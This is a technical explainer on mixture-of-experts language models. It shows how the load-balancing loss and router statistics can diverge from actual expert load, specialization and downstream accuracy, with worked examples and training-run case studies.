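# When internal training or routing signals diverge from downstream performance in neural networks

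## Routers, auxiliary losses and the outcomes they are used to track

Engineers and researchers often use measurements from inside a neural network to judge something else, such as how well the network will perform. The measurement is called a signal, and what it is used to judge is its outcome. For instance, they treat a falling training loss as a sign that a language model will do better on the tasks people use it for. Signals are convenient because a training program can log them at every step, whereas measuring the outcome may require a full round of benchmark tests. A signal diverges from its outcome when the signal improves but the outcome doesn't, or when the two rank the available options differently.

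Many of the known divergences come from mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models. In these models, a router selects which parts of the network to run for each token, and researchers can interpret statistics on those selections.

### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. It represents each token as a vector, which a stack of layers transforms step by step. In a dense transformer, the standard design for language models, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with N parallel subnetworks, called experts, and runs only k of them for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer et al., 2017) described the sparse form of this design, with up to thousands of experts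 and only a handful running per example.

Routing each token to only some of the experts increases a model's capacity without a matching rise in computation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the lab Reflection, describes a model with 256 experts and 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are used for any one token.

A small learned component, the router, picks the experts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, studied four open models in which the router is a single linear projection, with k ranging from 4 of 32 experts in GPT-OSS-20B to 8 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A toy layer with four experts and k = 2 is enough to follow the arithmetic. The router multiplies the token's vector by its weight matrix and produces one router score per expert, say 2.0, 0.3, 1.0 and −0.5. Top-k selection keeps the two highest, so experts 1 and 3 run. That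 pair is the token's route in this layer. The layer then converts the two surviving scores into gate weights, which are positive and add up to one, and uses them to mix the experts' outputs:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here S is the route, s the router scores, E_i(x) the output of expert i and y the output of the layer. Expert 1 gets a gate weight of 0.73 and expert 3 gets 0.27, while experts 2 and 4 are not used for this token. If expert 1 produces the vector (4, 0) and expert 3 produces (0, 2), the layer outputs (2.92, 0.54).

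Real models vary this procedure in ways that affect how their scores should be interpreted. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a version that applies the softmax (the exponentiate-and-normalize step above) to all the experts before selection. The toy layer would then have probabilities of 0.61, 0.11, 0.23 and 0.05, and the two gate weights would total 0.84 instead of 1. The model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) adds a separate bias to each score when it chooses experts but not when it weights their outputs, so an expert can be chosen even if its score alone would have been too low. In the first several blocks of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed hash of the token's identity determines the experts, so there is no learned score to interpret.

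After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 if that probability was one in two and 2.30 if it was one in ten. The language-modeling loss is the average cross-entropy over the training text. It depends on the experts that ran and doesn't directly measure how the others would have done.

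### Why routers collapse onto a few experts

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, a failure known as routing collapse. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a feedback loop behind it, in which an expert that receives more tokens trains faster and a better-trained expert attracts more tokens. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) points out that rarely used experts get too little gradient (the correction that training applies to each parameter) to become good enough for the router to select.

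*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces the problem to two experts, a softmax and positive feedback. Even in this model, the load jumps abruptly from shared to lopsided. The jump also shows hysteresis, meaning that reversing the conditions that caused the imbalance does not immediately remove it. The result shows that feedback can be enough to cause collapse, but not that it is the only cause in a network with hundreds of experts.

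Collapse is also slow to reverse, for a reason that lies in the softmax itself. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, write the motion of the routing probabilities p under gradient descent as

$$\dot{p} = -J(p)^2 g, \qquad J(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the probabilities. The matrix J enters twice. It scales the gradient that reaches the scores, and it scales the effect that a change in the scores has on the probabilities. For an expert whose probability is close to zero, both factors are close to zero, so the expert barely moves even when the gradient favors it. With two experts and a steady advantage for the suppressed one, the recovery time grows as the inverse of its starting probability: an expert at 0.001 needs about ten times as long as an expert at 0.01.

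Collapse wastes memory and can also worsen the model's loss. *OLMoE* (2024) compares training an open MoE model with and without a term that penalizes uneven load. The version with the penalty had lower training and validation loss after only a few billion tokens. The paper still calls removing the penalty an important direction for research, because the penalty constrains the model by forcing it to use every expert roughly equally.

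### The full training objective

The usual penalty is the load-balancing loss (LBL). It belongs to the family of auxiliary losses, which are terms added to the main objective to encourage some other property. For N experts,

$$L_{\mathrm{LBL}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where f_i is the expert load, meaning the share of all token assignments in the batch that expert i receives, and P_i is the mean probability that the router gives expert i across the batch. Suppose every token had the scores of the toy example. Experts 1 and 3 would each take half the assignments, and the LBL would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.23), or about 1.68. With load and probability both spread evenly it would be exactly 1.

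The load f comes from counting, so it has no useful gradient. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that the software therefore holds f constant and sends the gradient only through the probability P. Training lowers the probability of overloaded experts, which is expected to reduce their load.

A second auxiliary term, the router z-loss, keeps the scores from growing too large. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) writes it as an average over the T tokens of a batch:

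$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_{t,i}}\Big)^2$$

The z-loss for the toy token is 6.2. Adding 10 to all four scores would raise it to 156 without changing the route or the gate weights. The z-loss is meant to penalize large scores because they lose accuracy when the hardware rounds them to a few digits, and the errors can destabilize training. A low z-loss is not evidence that the experts are used evenly, because the z-loss governs numerical stability and the balancing loss governs usage, a distinction Li (2026) stresses in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

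Put together, the quantity that training minimizes is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{LBL}} + \mu L_z + \text{other terms}$$

with L_CE for cross-entropy and small coefficients λ and μ. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), an open research platform, uses 0.01 and 0.001. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one half, the toy example would contribute 0.69 from cross-entropy, 0.017 from the LBL and 0.006 from the z-loss. The auxiliary terms look negligible on that accounting, but Tao and colleagues note that their real weight also depends on how many layers contribute a term and on how the software averages them.

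The coefficients have less evidence behind them than their wide use might suggest. FLAME-MoE took its values from OLMoE, whose developers took 0.01 from earlier work without trying any other. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), too small a weight gives the auxiliary loss little effect, while too large a weight can pull the model away from its primary task. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared a model trained with the LBL against one balanced only by adjusting a bias on each expert, and found that the LBL made the experts' router weight vectors nearly three times more similar to one another. When those vectors are more alike, the differences between router scores shrink relative to what the scores have in common.

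Partly for this reason, several recent models balance mostly with the bias rather than the loss. Arcee's Trinity and DeepSeek-V4 do this, but both keep a small auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

### What people read from the signals

Each of these quantities, along with a few others, has a usual interpretation. One entry below involves sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than MoE models. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, which people can then try to interpret.

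| Signal | Outcome people infer from it | Direct check on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing loss | Even expert load | Count the assignments each expert receives |
| Router score | Usefulness of an expert for a token | Run a different route and compare the predictions |
| Selection frequency | Importance of an expert | Remove the expert and measure the damage |
| Training loss | Accuracy on tasks | Run the tasks |
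| SAE reconstruction error | Interpretability of the features | Test whether an explanation of a feature predicts when it is active |

Each of these inferences is plausible, and the signal in the left column often does correlate with the outcome in the right. But measuring the outcome takes more work than measuring the signal, so people skip it.

### How a signal and its outcome come apart

People sometimes use a signal to track something that training never tied it to. Selection frequency, for example, only counts how often an expert is chosen, and no term in the objective makes a frequently chosen expert important. Similarly, Li observes that low variation in load across experts helps the hardware run efficiently but does not necessarily indicate useful specialization, which is the degree to which different experts handle different kinds of input.

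*Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured the effective number of experts per input in a model with seven experts. This number is 1 when the router puts all its weight on one expert and 7 when it spreads the weight evenly. A change to the model called cross-modal conditioning raised the number from 1.88 to 3.25, but accuracy did not change significantly. The routing figures came from only three training runs and the accuracy figures from six, so the experiment may have missed a slight gain in accuracy.

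Optimizing a signal creates a different hazard, because training can lower its value in ways nobody intended. The LBL multiplies load by probability, and Tao and colleagues show that this product can fall while the load becomes less even. The z-loss has a subtler version of the problem. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, traces its gradient from the scores back through the network. Two models with nearly identical z-loss values can receive quite different parameter updates, and the logged z-loss can improve while rare tokens still produce very large gradients. In Kim's tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, adapting the z-loss to the architecture reduced the extreme gradients and left prediction quality about the same at low coefficients. The problem that the z-loss curve did not show in these tests was a risk to stability rather than a loss of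 quality.

Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, lists four mechanisms behind it. The closest to the LBL case is the "extremal" mechanism, in which optimization pushes a system out of the range where the correlation held.

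A signal can be accurate on average but wrong in the cases that matter most. Yoon and colleagues found that the router chose well on tokens the model was already confident about, where nearly any route would have worked, but its choices were uninformative on the uncertain tokens that decide hard reasoning problems. Those uncertain tokens made up only 6.9 percent of the total in their main test, so an average over all tokens could hide the problem.

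There is also good evidence that cross-entropy generally tracks downstream performance, meaning results on the tasks a model is used for. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained under several strategies for stretching limited data, and found that their downstream results fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss (cross-entropy on text held out from training). For hard benchmarks such as the mathematics test GSM8K, however, the comparison used the probability the model gave to the reference answer, because accuracy was near chance at those sizes. This substitute is sensible, but it is itself a language-modeling loss, so its agreement with validation loss is less surprising than the agreement on benchmarks scored by accuracy.

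The correlation is much less useful for choosing between two particular models. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with augmented data had lower loss than the baseline and beat its mean accuracy of 41.0 percent, but the model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. Gaps that small could be noise at 150 million parameters. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the result in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), where a wide 64-layer model reached a clearly lower training loss than a narrow 256-layer model on the same 250 billion tokens but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

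Further training can make pretraining loss a less reliable guide to downstream performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks parameters during training. In three of the five groups, some models with lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than models with higher loss. All five groups also contained pairs in which the model with lower loss did better, so a developer who looked at only a few pairs could easily conclude that the loss was a reliable guide.

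### The order of work

The first step in checking a signal is to define it and its outcome separately, in measurable terms. "The experts are balanced" is too vague because it could refer to the load-balancing loss (LBL), the assignments counted over a batch, or the work each processor receives. The experts can be balanced by one of these measures and not by another.

The next step is to examine the objective to see what training could guarantee even if it fully succeeded. This takes little effort and settles some questions. Cross-entropy scores only the route the model used, so a low value does not show that this route was the best available. The load-balancing loss (LBL) constrains a product, and a low value is not enough to judge either factor individually.

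Measuring the signal and the outcome together, on the same layer and the same tokens, is enough to establish a divergence if they disagree. Agreement may still be a coincidence of the conditions, so an intervention gives a stronger test. For a router score, the intervention is to hold the model fixed and run a counterfactual route, one of the same size that the router did not choose, to see what the model would have predicted. For a training coefficient, it is to restart from a saved checkpoint and change only the coefficient.

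Engineers have a reason to change the signal, the objective or the decision based on them only at this point. The correction needs its own test, because an outcome becomes another signal once engineers start to train on it. Yoon and colleagues, for example, adjusted a router to favor routes that improved next-token prediction on problems from the MATH dataset, then measured how often the model solved separate problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions.

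## Checking the load-balancing loss against the actual load

The load-balancing loss (LBL) is one of the easier signals to check, because computing it already requires measuring each expert's actual load f. A log that keeps only the LBL loses the individual loads, because the LBL multiplies each one by the expert's mean probability P and sums the products over all experts.

Engineers usually assume that a lower load-balancing loss (LBL) means a more even load and that the lowest possible value means perfect balance. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) makes the standard claim that uniform routing minimizes the loss, giving an LBL of 1.

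The claim would be true if P always equaled f. The LBL would then be

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^2 = 1 + N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^2$$

The second term is a squared distance from even load, so it is zero only when the load is perfectly balanced. But P can differ from f, because the router's selection rule requires only that the selected experts score higher than the others on each token. An expert selected at a router probability of 0.99 and one selected at 0.51 each add one assignment to the count, but the first adds nearly twice as much to P.

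### A cross-term instead of a distance

To see what the LBL measures when P and f differ, let u be the uniform load, a vector with 1/N in every position. Writing f as u + (f − u) and P as u + (P − u), and multiplying out, gives

$$N f\cdot P = N\big[\,u\cdot u + u\cdot(P-u) + (f-u)\cdot u + (f-u)\cdot(P-u)\,\big]$$

The first product, u·u, is 1/N. The two middle products vanish, because f and P each add up to one and so their deviations from u add up to zero. What remains is the centered form of the loss:

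$$L_{\mathrm{LBL}} = 1 + N\,(f-u)\cdot(P-u)$$

For each expert, the last term multiplies the excess load by the excess probability. The toy layer in the previous section had a load of (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and mean probabilities of (0.61, 0.11, 0.23, 0.05). Their deviations from 0.25 are (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) and (0.36, −0.14, −0.02, −0.20). The products sum to 0.17, and 1 + 4 × 0.17 gives 1.68, as before.

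This cross-term, unlike a squared distance, can be negative. It is positive when the busy experts also hold more than their share of probability and negative when they hold less. It is zero if either vector is uniform, however uneven the other is. The table below gives example values for two experts when one runs per token. The last column divides the largest load by the mean load, so 1.0 is perfect balance and 2.0 is total collapse.

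| Load f | Mean probability P | LBL | Largest load / mean load |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.94 | 1.8 |

With the load fixed at 0.9 to 0.1, the LBL can be above, at or below 1, depending only on P. With an even load, it is exactly 1 whatever P is. Any value other than 1 therefore proves that the load is uneven, while a value of 1 can occur with either an even or an uneven load. An LBL of 0.94, for example, means that the load is uneven, not that the layer is slightly better than balanced.

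### Token gerrymandering

The smallest useful example has two experts and six tokens, with one expert selected per token.

| Tokens | Probability of expert 1 | Probability of expert 2 | Selected expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |

Expert 1 receives two of the six tokens and expert 2 receives four, so f = (1/3, 2/3). Expert 1's probabilities add up to 2 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.6, and dividing by six gives P = (3/5, 2/5). The loss is

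$$2\Big(\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{5} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{5}\Big) = \frac{14}{15} \approx 0.93$$

The centered form gives the same answer. The load deviates from an even split by (−1/6, 1/6) and the probability by (1/10, −1/10). The dot product of these deviations is −1/30, so the loss is 1 + 2(−1/30) = 14/15.

This layer can be balanced without changing P. If expert 1 had a probability of 0.8 on three tokens and 0.4 on the other three, P would still be (3/5, 2/5), but each expert would receive three tokens and the LBL would be 1. Moving from that balanced split to the two-to-four split therefore lowers the loss while making the load less even.

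In Olmo-core, an open codebase for training language models, this pattern is called token gerrymandering. In a gerrymandered election, one party's votes are packed into a few districts that it wins overwhelmingly, and the other party wins the remaining districts by small margins. Here expert 1 has more of the total probability but wins only two tokens, because so much of that probability is on tokens it would have won with less.

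### How low an uneven layer can push the loss

The six-token example is not the worst case. Let x be the share of tokens that go to the less busy of the two experts, so that f = (x, 1 − x) with x at most one half. If a token gives that expert probability q, its contribution to f·P is

$$xq + (1-x)(1-q)$$

This falls as q rises, so the loss is lowest when q is as high as the selection rule permits. On tokens that go to the less busy expert, q can approach 1, and the contribution approaches x. On tokens that go to the busy expert, q has to stay below one half, and the contribution approaches 1/2. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the lowest LBL available at a given split:

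$$2\Big[x\cdot x + (1-x)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\Big] = 1 - x + 2x^2$$

Setting the derivative, −1 + 4x, to zero gives x = 1/4 and a loss of 7/8. With two experts, the loss is therefore lower when the load is split one to three than when it is balanced. For the example's two-to-four split, the formula gives 8/9, slightly below the 14/15 computed from the actual scores. A real router can approach 7/8 and 8/9 but not reach them, because a softmax never produces a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

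The gap widens with more experts. In an early example from Liu's *Mixture of Experts* (2024), one expert has a probability just under 1/2 on every token but is never selected, while the other experts split the tokens evenly. The loss approaches 3/4 with three experts and 1/2 as the number of experts grows. Other arrangements give losses below 1/2, which Liu took to be the lowest possible value.

Suppose instead that a layer has 64 experts, of which 16 share the tokens evenly and 48 never run. On each token the winner has a probability slightly above 1/49 and each of the 48 unused experts has one slightly below 1/49. The other 15 working experts have almost none. Each working expert has a load of 1/16, but because it holds probability only on the tokens it wins, its mean probability is about 1/16 × 1/49, or 1/784. The unused experts have no load and contribute nothing to the sum. The loss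 is therefore about

$$64 \times 16 \times \frac{1}{16}\times\frac{1}{784} \approx 0.08$$

Three quarters of the layer is idle, and the LBL is less than a tenth of its value at perfect balance. For A working experts out of N, with one selected per token, the same construction gives

$$\frac{N}{A\,(N-A+1)}$$

Setting A to N − 1 gives Liu's example. The formula gives 1 both when all the experts are working and when only one is. Selecting more experts per token weakens the effect. With 16 of 64 experts working and four selected per token, the limit is about 0.31.

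All of these examples choose each token's probabilities freely. A real router computes them from the token's vector with one shared set of weights, and it may be unable to produce anything so extreme. The examples show only that the LBL doesn't rule such layers out. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, similarly observe that balanced routing does not globally minimize the auxiliary loss, and they monitor the load itself. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, used language models to search for a better balancing loss, and the search added a term for experts that receive almost no tokens. They describe that term as closing a blind spot in the product of f and P.

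### Why the gradient still pushes toward balance

The LBL can be low even when a layer is badly unbalanced. It still often works because training uses only its gradient, which is much more reliable than its value.

kexue.fm's *MoE Tour*, a series of posts on the design of MoE models, derives the LBL from the loss an engineer would actually want, which is half the squared distance between f and u. Since f has no useful gradient, the derivation keeps its value but sends the gradient through P, a substitution known as the straight-through estimator. The gradient becomes

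$$\sum_i \Big(f_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\nabla P_i = \sum_i f_i \nabla P_i$$

The two sides are equal because the P_i always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. The right side is also the gradient of the LBL with f held constant, apart from the factor N. The LBL therefore has the same gradient as a sensible measure of imbalance, up to that factor, but a different value. kexue.fm concludes that the LBL is not a true loss and that a smaller value is not necessarily better.

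For a softmax router that selects one expert per token, the derivative of the LBL with respect to the score of expert i on token t is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{LBL}}}{\partial s_{t,i}} = \frac{N}{T}\,p_{t,i}\Big(f_i - \sum_j f_j\, p_{t,j}\Big)$$

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability. The sum in the parentheses is the average load of the experts, weighted by how probable each one is for this token. Training raises the scores of experts whose load is below that average and lowers the scores of those above it.

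On the third token of the six-token example, the weighted average load is 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3, or 0.53. Expert 1's load of 0.33 is below this average, so its derivative is negative (about −0.027) and training raises its score. Expert 2's load of 0.67 is above the average, and its derivative is equal and opposite. If this intended correction continues until expert 1 receives one of the four contested tokens, each expert will have three tokens.

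If the language-modeling loss is lower when those four tokens go to expert 2, the balancing gradient may move their probabilities only from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.49 and 0.51, where the gradients of the two losses cancel. The LBL then falls from 0.93 to 0.89 because P has changed, but the load is still two to four.

When the load is even, every f_i equals the weighted average and the derivative is zero, so the LBL doesn't push a balanced router toward the lower values that exist elsewhere. If something else unbalances the router, what training does next can't be predicted from the algebra alone, because it depends on how the router moves across the boundaries between experts, where f changes abruptly and the gradient changes with it.

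### When the whole objective rewards a worse model

The other terms of the objective determine whether an unbalanced state is attractive overall. Suppose a change in routing harms the model's predictions but lowers the LBL. Writing Δ for the change in each quantity on the same batch of text, the total objective falls exactly when

$$\lambda\,(-\Delta L_{\mathrm{LBL}}) > \Delta L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \Delta L_{\mathrm{other}}$$

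where λ is the coefficient of the LBL and L_CE is cross-entropy. A larger λ doesn't change which routings minimize the LBL on its own. It raises the price in cross-entropy that the objective will accept for reaching one of them.

The effective weight of λ depends on how the software combines the layers, so no single value is dangerous in general. At perfect balance, λ = 0.05 adds 2.35 to the objective if the program sums the LBL over 47 layers, but 0.05 if it averages over them.

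Olmo-core's developers observed such a trade-off in a real training run. The model had 48 layers. The first was dense, and each of the other 47 had 64 experts, four of which ran per token. The load-balancing loss was summed over the layers and multiplied by a coefficient of 0.05. At step 17,000, after 71.3 billion tokens, they loaded the saved model and optimizer state into a second run and changed only the coefficient, to 0.005. Because both runs start from the same checkpoint, this is a closer comparison than training two models from scratch, whose early differences could grow during training.

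The table gives medians over an early window (roughly the first thousand steps after the branch) and a late window (steps 24,000 to 25,669). Imbalance is the largest load divided by the mean load in the worst layer on the worst device.

| Run | Measurement | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 0.05 | Cross-entropy | 2.473 | 2.523 | +2.0% |
| | LBL, summed over 47 layers | 46.864 | 41.278 | −11.9% |
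| | Worst-case imbalance | 2.748 | 6.317 | +129.9% |
| Coefficient 0.005 | Cross-entropy | 2.469 | 2.358 | −4.5% |
| | LBL, summed over 47 layers | about 47 | about 47 | stable |
| | Worst-case imbalance | 2.655 | 2.544 | −4.2% |

An engineer watching only the LBL would have preferred the run with the larger coefficient, even though it was getting worse in both of the ways that mattered. An imbalance of 6.317 means the busiest expert in the worst layer was processing about 39 percent of the tokens there, compared with 6 percent under perfect balance. The median imbalance also rose in all 47 layers. Over the branched part of the run, the worst-case imbalance tended to rise as the LBL fell (rank correlation −0.87).

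The condition above can be checked against these numbers. The summed LBL fell by 5.586, which lowered the total objective by 0.279 at a coefficient of 0.05, while cross-entropy rose by 0.050. The net change of −0.229 matches the fall in the total objective from 4.820 to 4.591, so the optimizer was reducing its objective even though cross-entropy rose. The rest of each total is a small z-loss on the model's output layer, which barely changed.

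A rise of 0.050 understates the harm, because the model should have been improving over those steps. The run with the smaller coefficient reached 2.358, 0.165 lower than the unbalanced model. Even that gap is smaller than the amount by which the fall in the LBL lowered the objective. With the original coefficient of 0.05, cross-entropy plus the balancing terms comes to about 4.71 for the healthier model and 4.59 for the unbalanced one, so the worse model scores better. With a coefficient of 0.005, the ranking reverses, with totals of about 2.59 for the healthier model and 2.73 for the unbalanced one. The ranking switches at a coefficient of about 0.03, but that threshold applies only to this pair of runs and this way of adding up the layers.

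The experiment is good evidence that a model can fail this way in ordinary training, but it is a single pair of runs in one configuration, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. The measurements also come from training batches that varied, whereas the condition strictly applies to a fixed batch.

The cause is less certain than the divergence. The LBL in these runs used the load and probabilities within each sequence, and its late value averages 0.88 per layer. By the centered form, the busy experts within a sequence must have had less than their share of probability on average. This is consistent with token gerrymandering, but it does not show that the probability went to idle experts, as in the 64-expert construction, or that this caused the imbalance measured across the batch. Settling the question would require f and P from the same layer and tokens, which the archived logs do not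 contain.

### A starved layer with a normal loss

The LBL often reflects the actual load. *Slicing and Dicing* plots cross-entropy, LBL and imbalance separately for five model sizes. The setting with the weakest balancing, a coefficient of 0.0001 and no bias correction, had a higher LBL and a higher imbalance overall.

The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a case in which the load-balancing loss looked normal even though the load was uneven. The model has 56 layers with 96 experts each, and each layer runs only one expert per token. In early experiments with the ordinary load-balancing loss, the busiest expert in the lowest layer received nearly three times its even share of tokens, and the least busy received almost none.

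The team then plotted f and P separately for two layers. In layer 52, near the top of the model, the load was approximately even but the probabilities were uneven. In layer 0, the probabilities had become nearly uniform while the load remained very uneven. The LBL was close to 1 in both layers, as the centered form predicts whenever either vector is uniform.

The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* describes this as a shortcut to the ideal minimum of the loss. The minimum is not strictly 1, as the earlier examples show, but the report is right that the router can lower the loss by flattening its probabilities, without sending tokens to different experts. This case is also harder to detect than the Olmo-core one, because an alarm set to go off when the LBL dropped below 1 would have caught the Olmo-core run but missed this layer.

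The team attributes the problem to sparsity, arguing that tokens in the lower layers are harder to spread evenly when only one expert in 96 can run. This explanation has some support, since the load in the lowest layer became much more even when the team let two to eight experts run per token in the first eight layers for most of training. However, that result does not explain why the problem affects the lower layers in particular. The problem is also not specific to the LBL, since adding a bias-based correction made the imbalance in layer 0 worse, with one expert receiving nearly 40 times its even share.

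*929 MoE*, a log of training runs published on Weights & Biases, records a similar pattern in a less sparse, Mixtral-style model. Trained with the LBL, the model had almost balanced load in every layer except the first. The parallel is loose, because uneven load in a first layer can have causes other than a flattened P, but it is still a reason to look at each layer separately. If one layer of a 56-layer model has an imbalance of 3 and the rest have 1.1, the average is 1.13, which practically hides the faulty layer.

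### What to log

The most useful addition to a training log is each MoE layer's largest expert load divided by its mean expert load. This ratio equals N times the largest f, and the software already computes f for the LBL. Many papers subtract one from the ratio, so that perfect balance is 0, and call the result MaxVio (for maximal violation). Li, Jin and colleagues describe MaxVio as the dominant metric for detecting router collapse. Jiang and colleagues instead use the largest absolute gap anywhere in the model between the share of tokens an expert receives and the even share k/N.

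The ratio's maximum depends on the model. An expert can receive each token at most once, so its load cannot exceed 1/k of the assignments and the ratio cannot exceed N/k. This limit is 16 for the Olmo-core model and 96 for Sigma-MoE-Tiny, so a ratio of 6 is more extreme for the Olmo-core model.

The ratio also depends only on the busiest expert. In a layer with 64 experts, it is 4 if 16 experts share all the tokens equally and 48 receive none, but also if one expert receives four times its share and the other 63 each receive 95 percent of theirs. Only the first layer has lost most of its capacity. Logging the share of starved experts, also called the dead-expert ratio, distinguishes the two cases, since it is 75 percent in the first layer and zero in the second.

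Counting only the experts that receive no tokens is too strict, because an expert that receives a handful per batch is barely used either. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but 6.4 percent of an expert's even share would be a reasonable place to start, since the extra term in *ShinkaEvolve* takes effect below that level. *ShinkaEvolve* measures imbalance by summing every expert's absolute deviation from an even load, so the measure does not depend on the busiest expert alone.

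How the load is distributed also affects hardware speed. In the Olmo-core developers' tests on a single processor, with total arithmetic held fixed, typical throughput fell from about 96 percent of its reference level to 89 percent as the load became more concentrated. Two load patterns with the same maximum could run at different speeds.

Some training systems cap the number of tokens an expert may accept and drop the rest, so the measured load also depends on whether the software counts tokens before or after the drop. Suppose four experts receive requests for 5, 1, 3 and 3 tokens and each may accept three. The experts then process 3, 1, 3 and 3. The ratio of the highest load to the mean is 1.67 for the requests and 1.2 for the processed tokens, so the load looks more balanced only because the system dropped two assignments. When a system drops tokens, its log should include both the requests,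 which show the router's choices, and the processed tokens, which show what work the experts did and what they learned from.

If the experts are spread across several processors, the total for each processor needs its own entry. In the same example, putting the first two experts on one processor and the last two on another gives each processor six requests, even though the experts are unbalanced. Conversely, several moderately busy experts on one processor can slow down the whole step.

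None of these measurements explains why the load is uneven. To find out, an engineer has to log f and P from the same layer and the same set of tokens, then compute the cross-term N(f − u)·(P − u) and the lengths of f − u and P − u. In Sigma-MoE-Tiny's lowest layer, the length of P − u would be close to zero, but the length of f − u would not. In a gerrymandered layer, both lengths would be substantial and the cross-term would be negative. An ordinary correlation coefficient between f and P is a poor substitute because it is undefined when either vector is uniform and ignores the size of the deviations.

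A more direct test for gerrymandering is to add up the probability the router assigns to experts that receive few or no tokens. In the 64-expert construction, the 48 unused experts get 98 percent of the probability. It also helps to measure the margin between the last expert selected and the first one rejected, since gerrymandering depends on small margins. These checks are still needed when the LBL is averaged over a whole batch instead of over each sequence, because the same algebra applies to any set of tokens.

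Cross-entropy needs a separate curve from the total objective. In the Olmo-core run with the larger coefficient, the total fell by 4.8 percent while cross-entropy rose by 2 percent, so a plot of the total alone would have suggested steady progress. An engineer can judge a particular change in routing by evaluating checkpoints from before and after it on the same held-out text, which removes the variation between training batches.

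A healthy load does not guarantee that the experts contribute anything. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 768 experts per layer, eight selected per token, and found that the effect of the experts in the lower layers had shrunk to almost nothing. The training loss, validation loss and load metrics all looked healthy. Removing every routed expert from those layers barely changed the model's quality.

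## Checking whether routing statistics show specialized experts

An even load shows that a layer uses all its experts, but not that the experts have learned different things. A router that ignored its input and picked an expert at random for every token would also produce an even load over enough tokens. Every expert would then train on the same mixture of text, so they would have nothing different to learn.

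The table compares this router with one that separates two languages, using 100 tokens of each.

| Router | Thai to expert 1 | Hindi to expert 1 | Thai to expert 2 | Hindi to expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| By language | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Every expert receives 100 tokens either way. An expert's load is only this total, whereas specialization depends on which kinds of input make it up. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the random router to argue that balance, specialization and accuracy need separate measurements.

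### Grouping examples by their gradients

Li, Du and colleagues measure specialization by which examples train each expert. Examples with similar gradients would change the parameters in similar ways, while examples with opposing gradients partly cancel each other if they train the same expert. Gradient-mass purity is the share of an expert's gradient, measured by length, that comes from its dominant task. If sentiment examples contribute 6 units of gradient length to an expert and paraphrase examples 4, its purity is 0.6.

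The team also designed a training method, gradient-aligned routing (GAR), that rewards the router for grouping examples with similar gradients. It works as follows:

1. The training program takes groups of up to eight examples from the same task and computes each group's gradient from the ordinary task loss. It adds up the matching entries across all the experts, so each group m has one vector g_m, whichever experts it used.
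2. It averages the router's probabilities over the group. The result, p_mk, is the group's probability of going to expert k.
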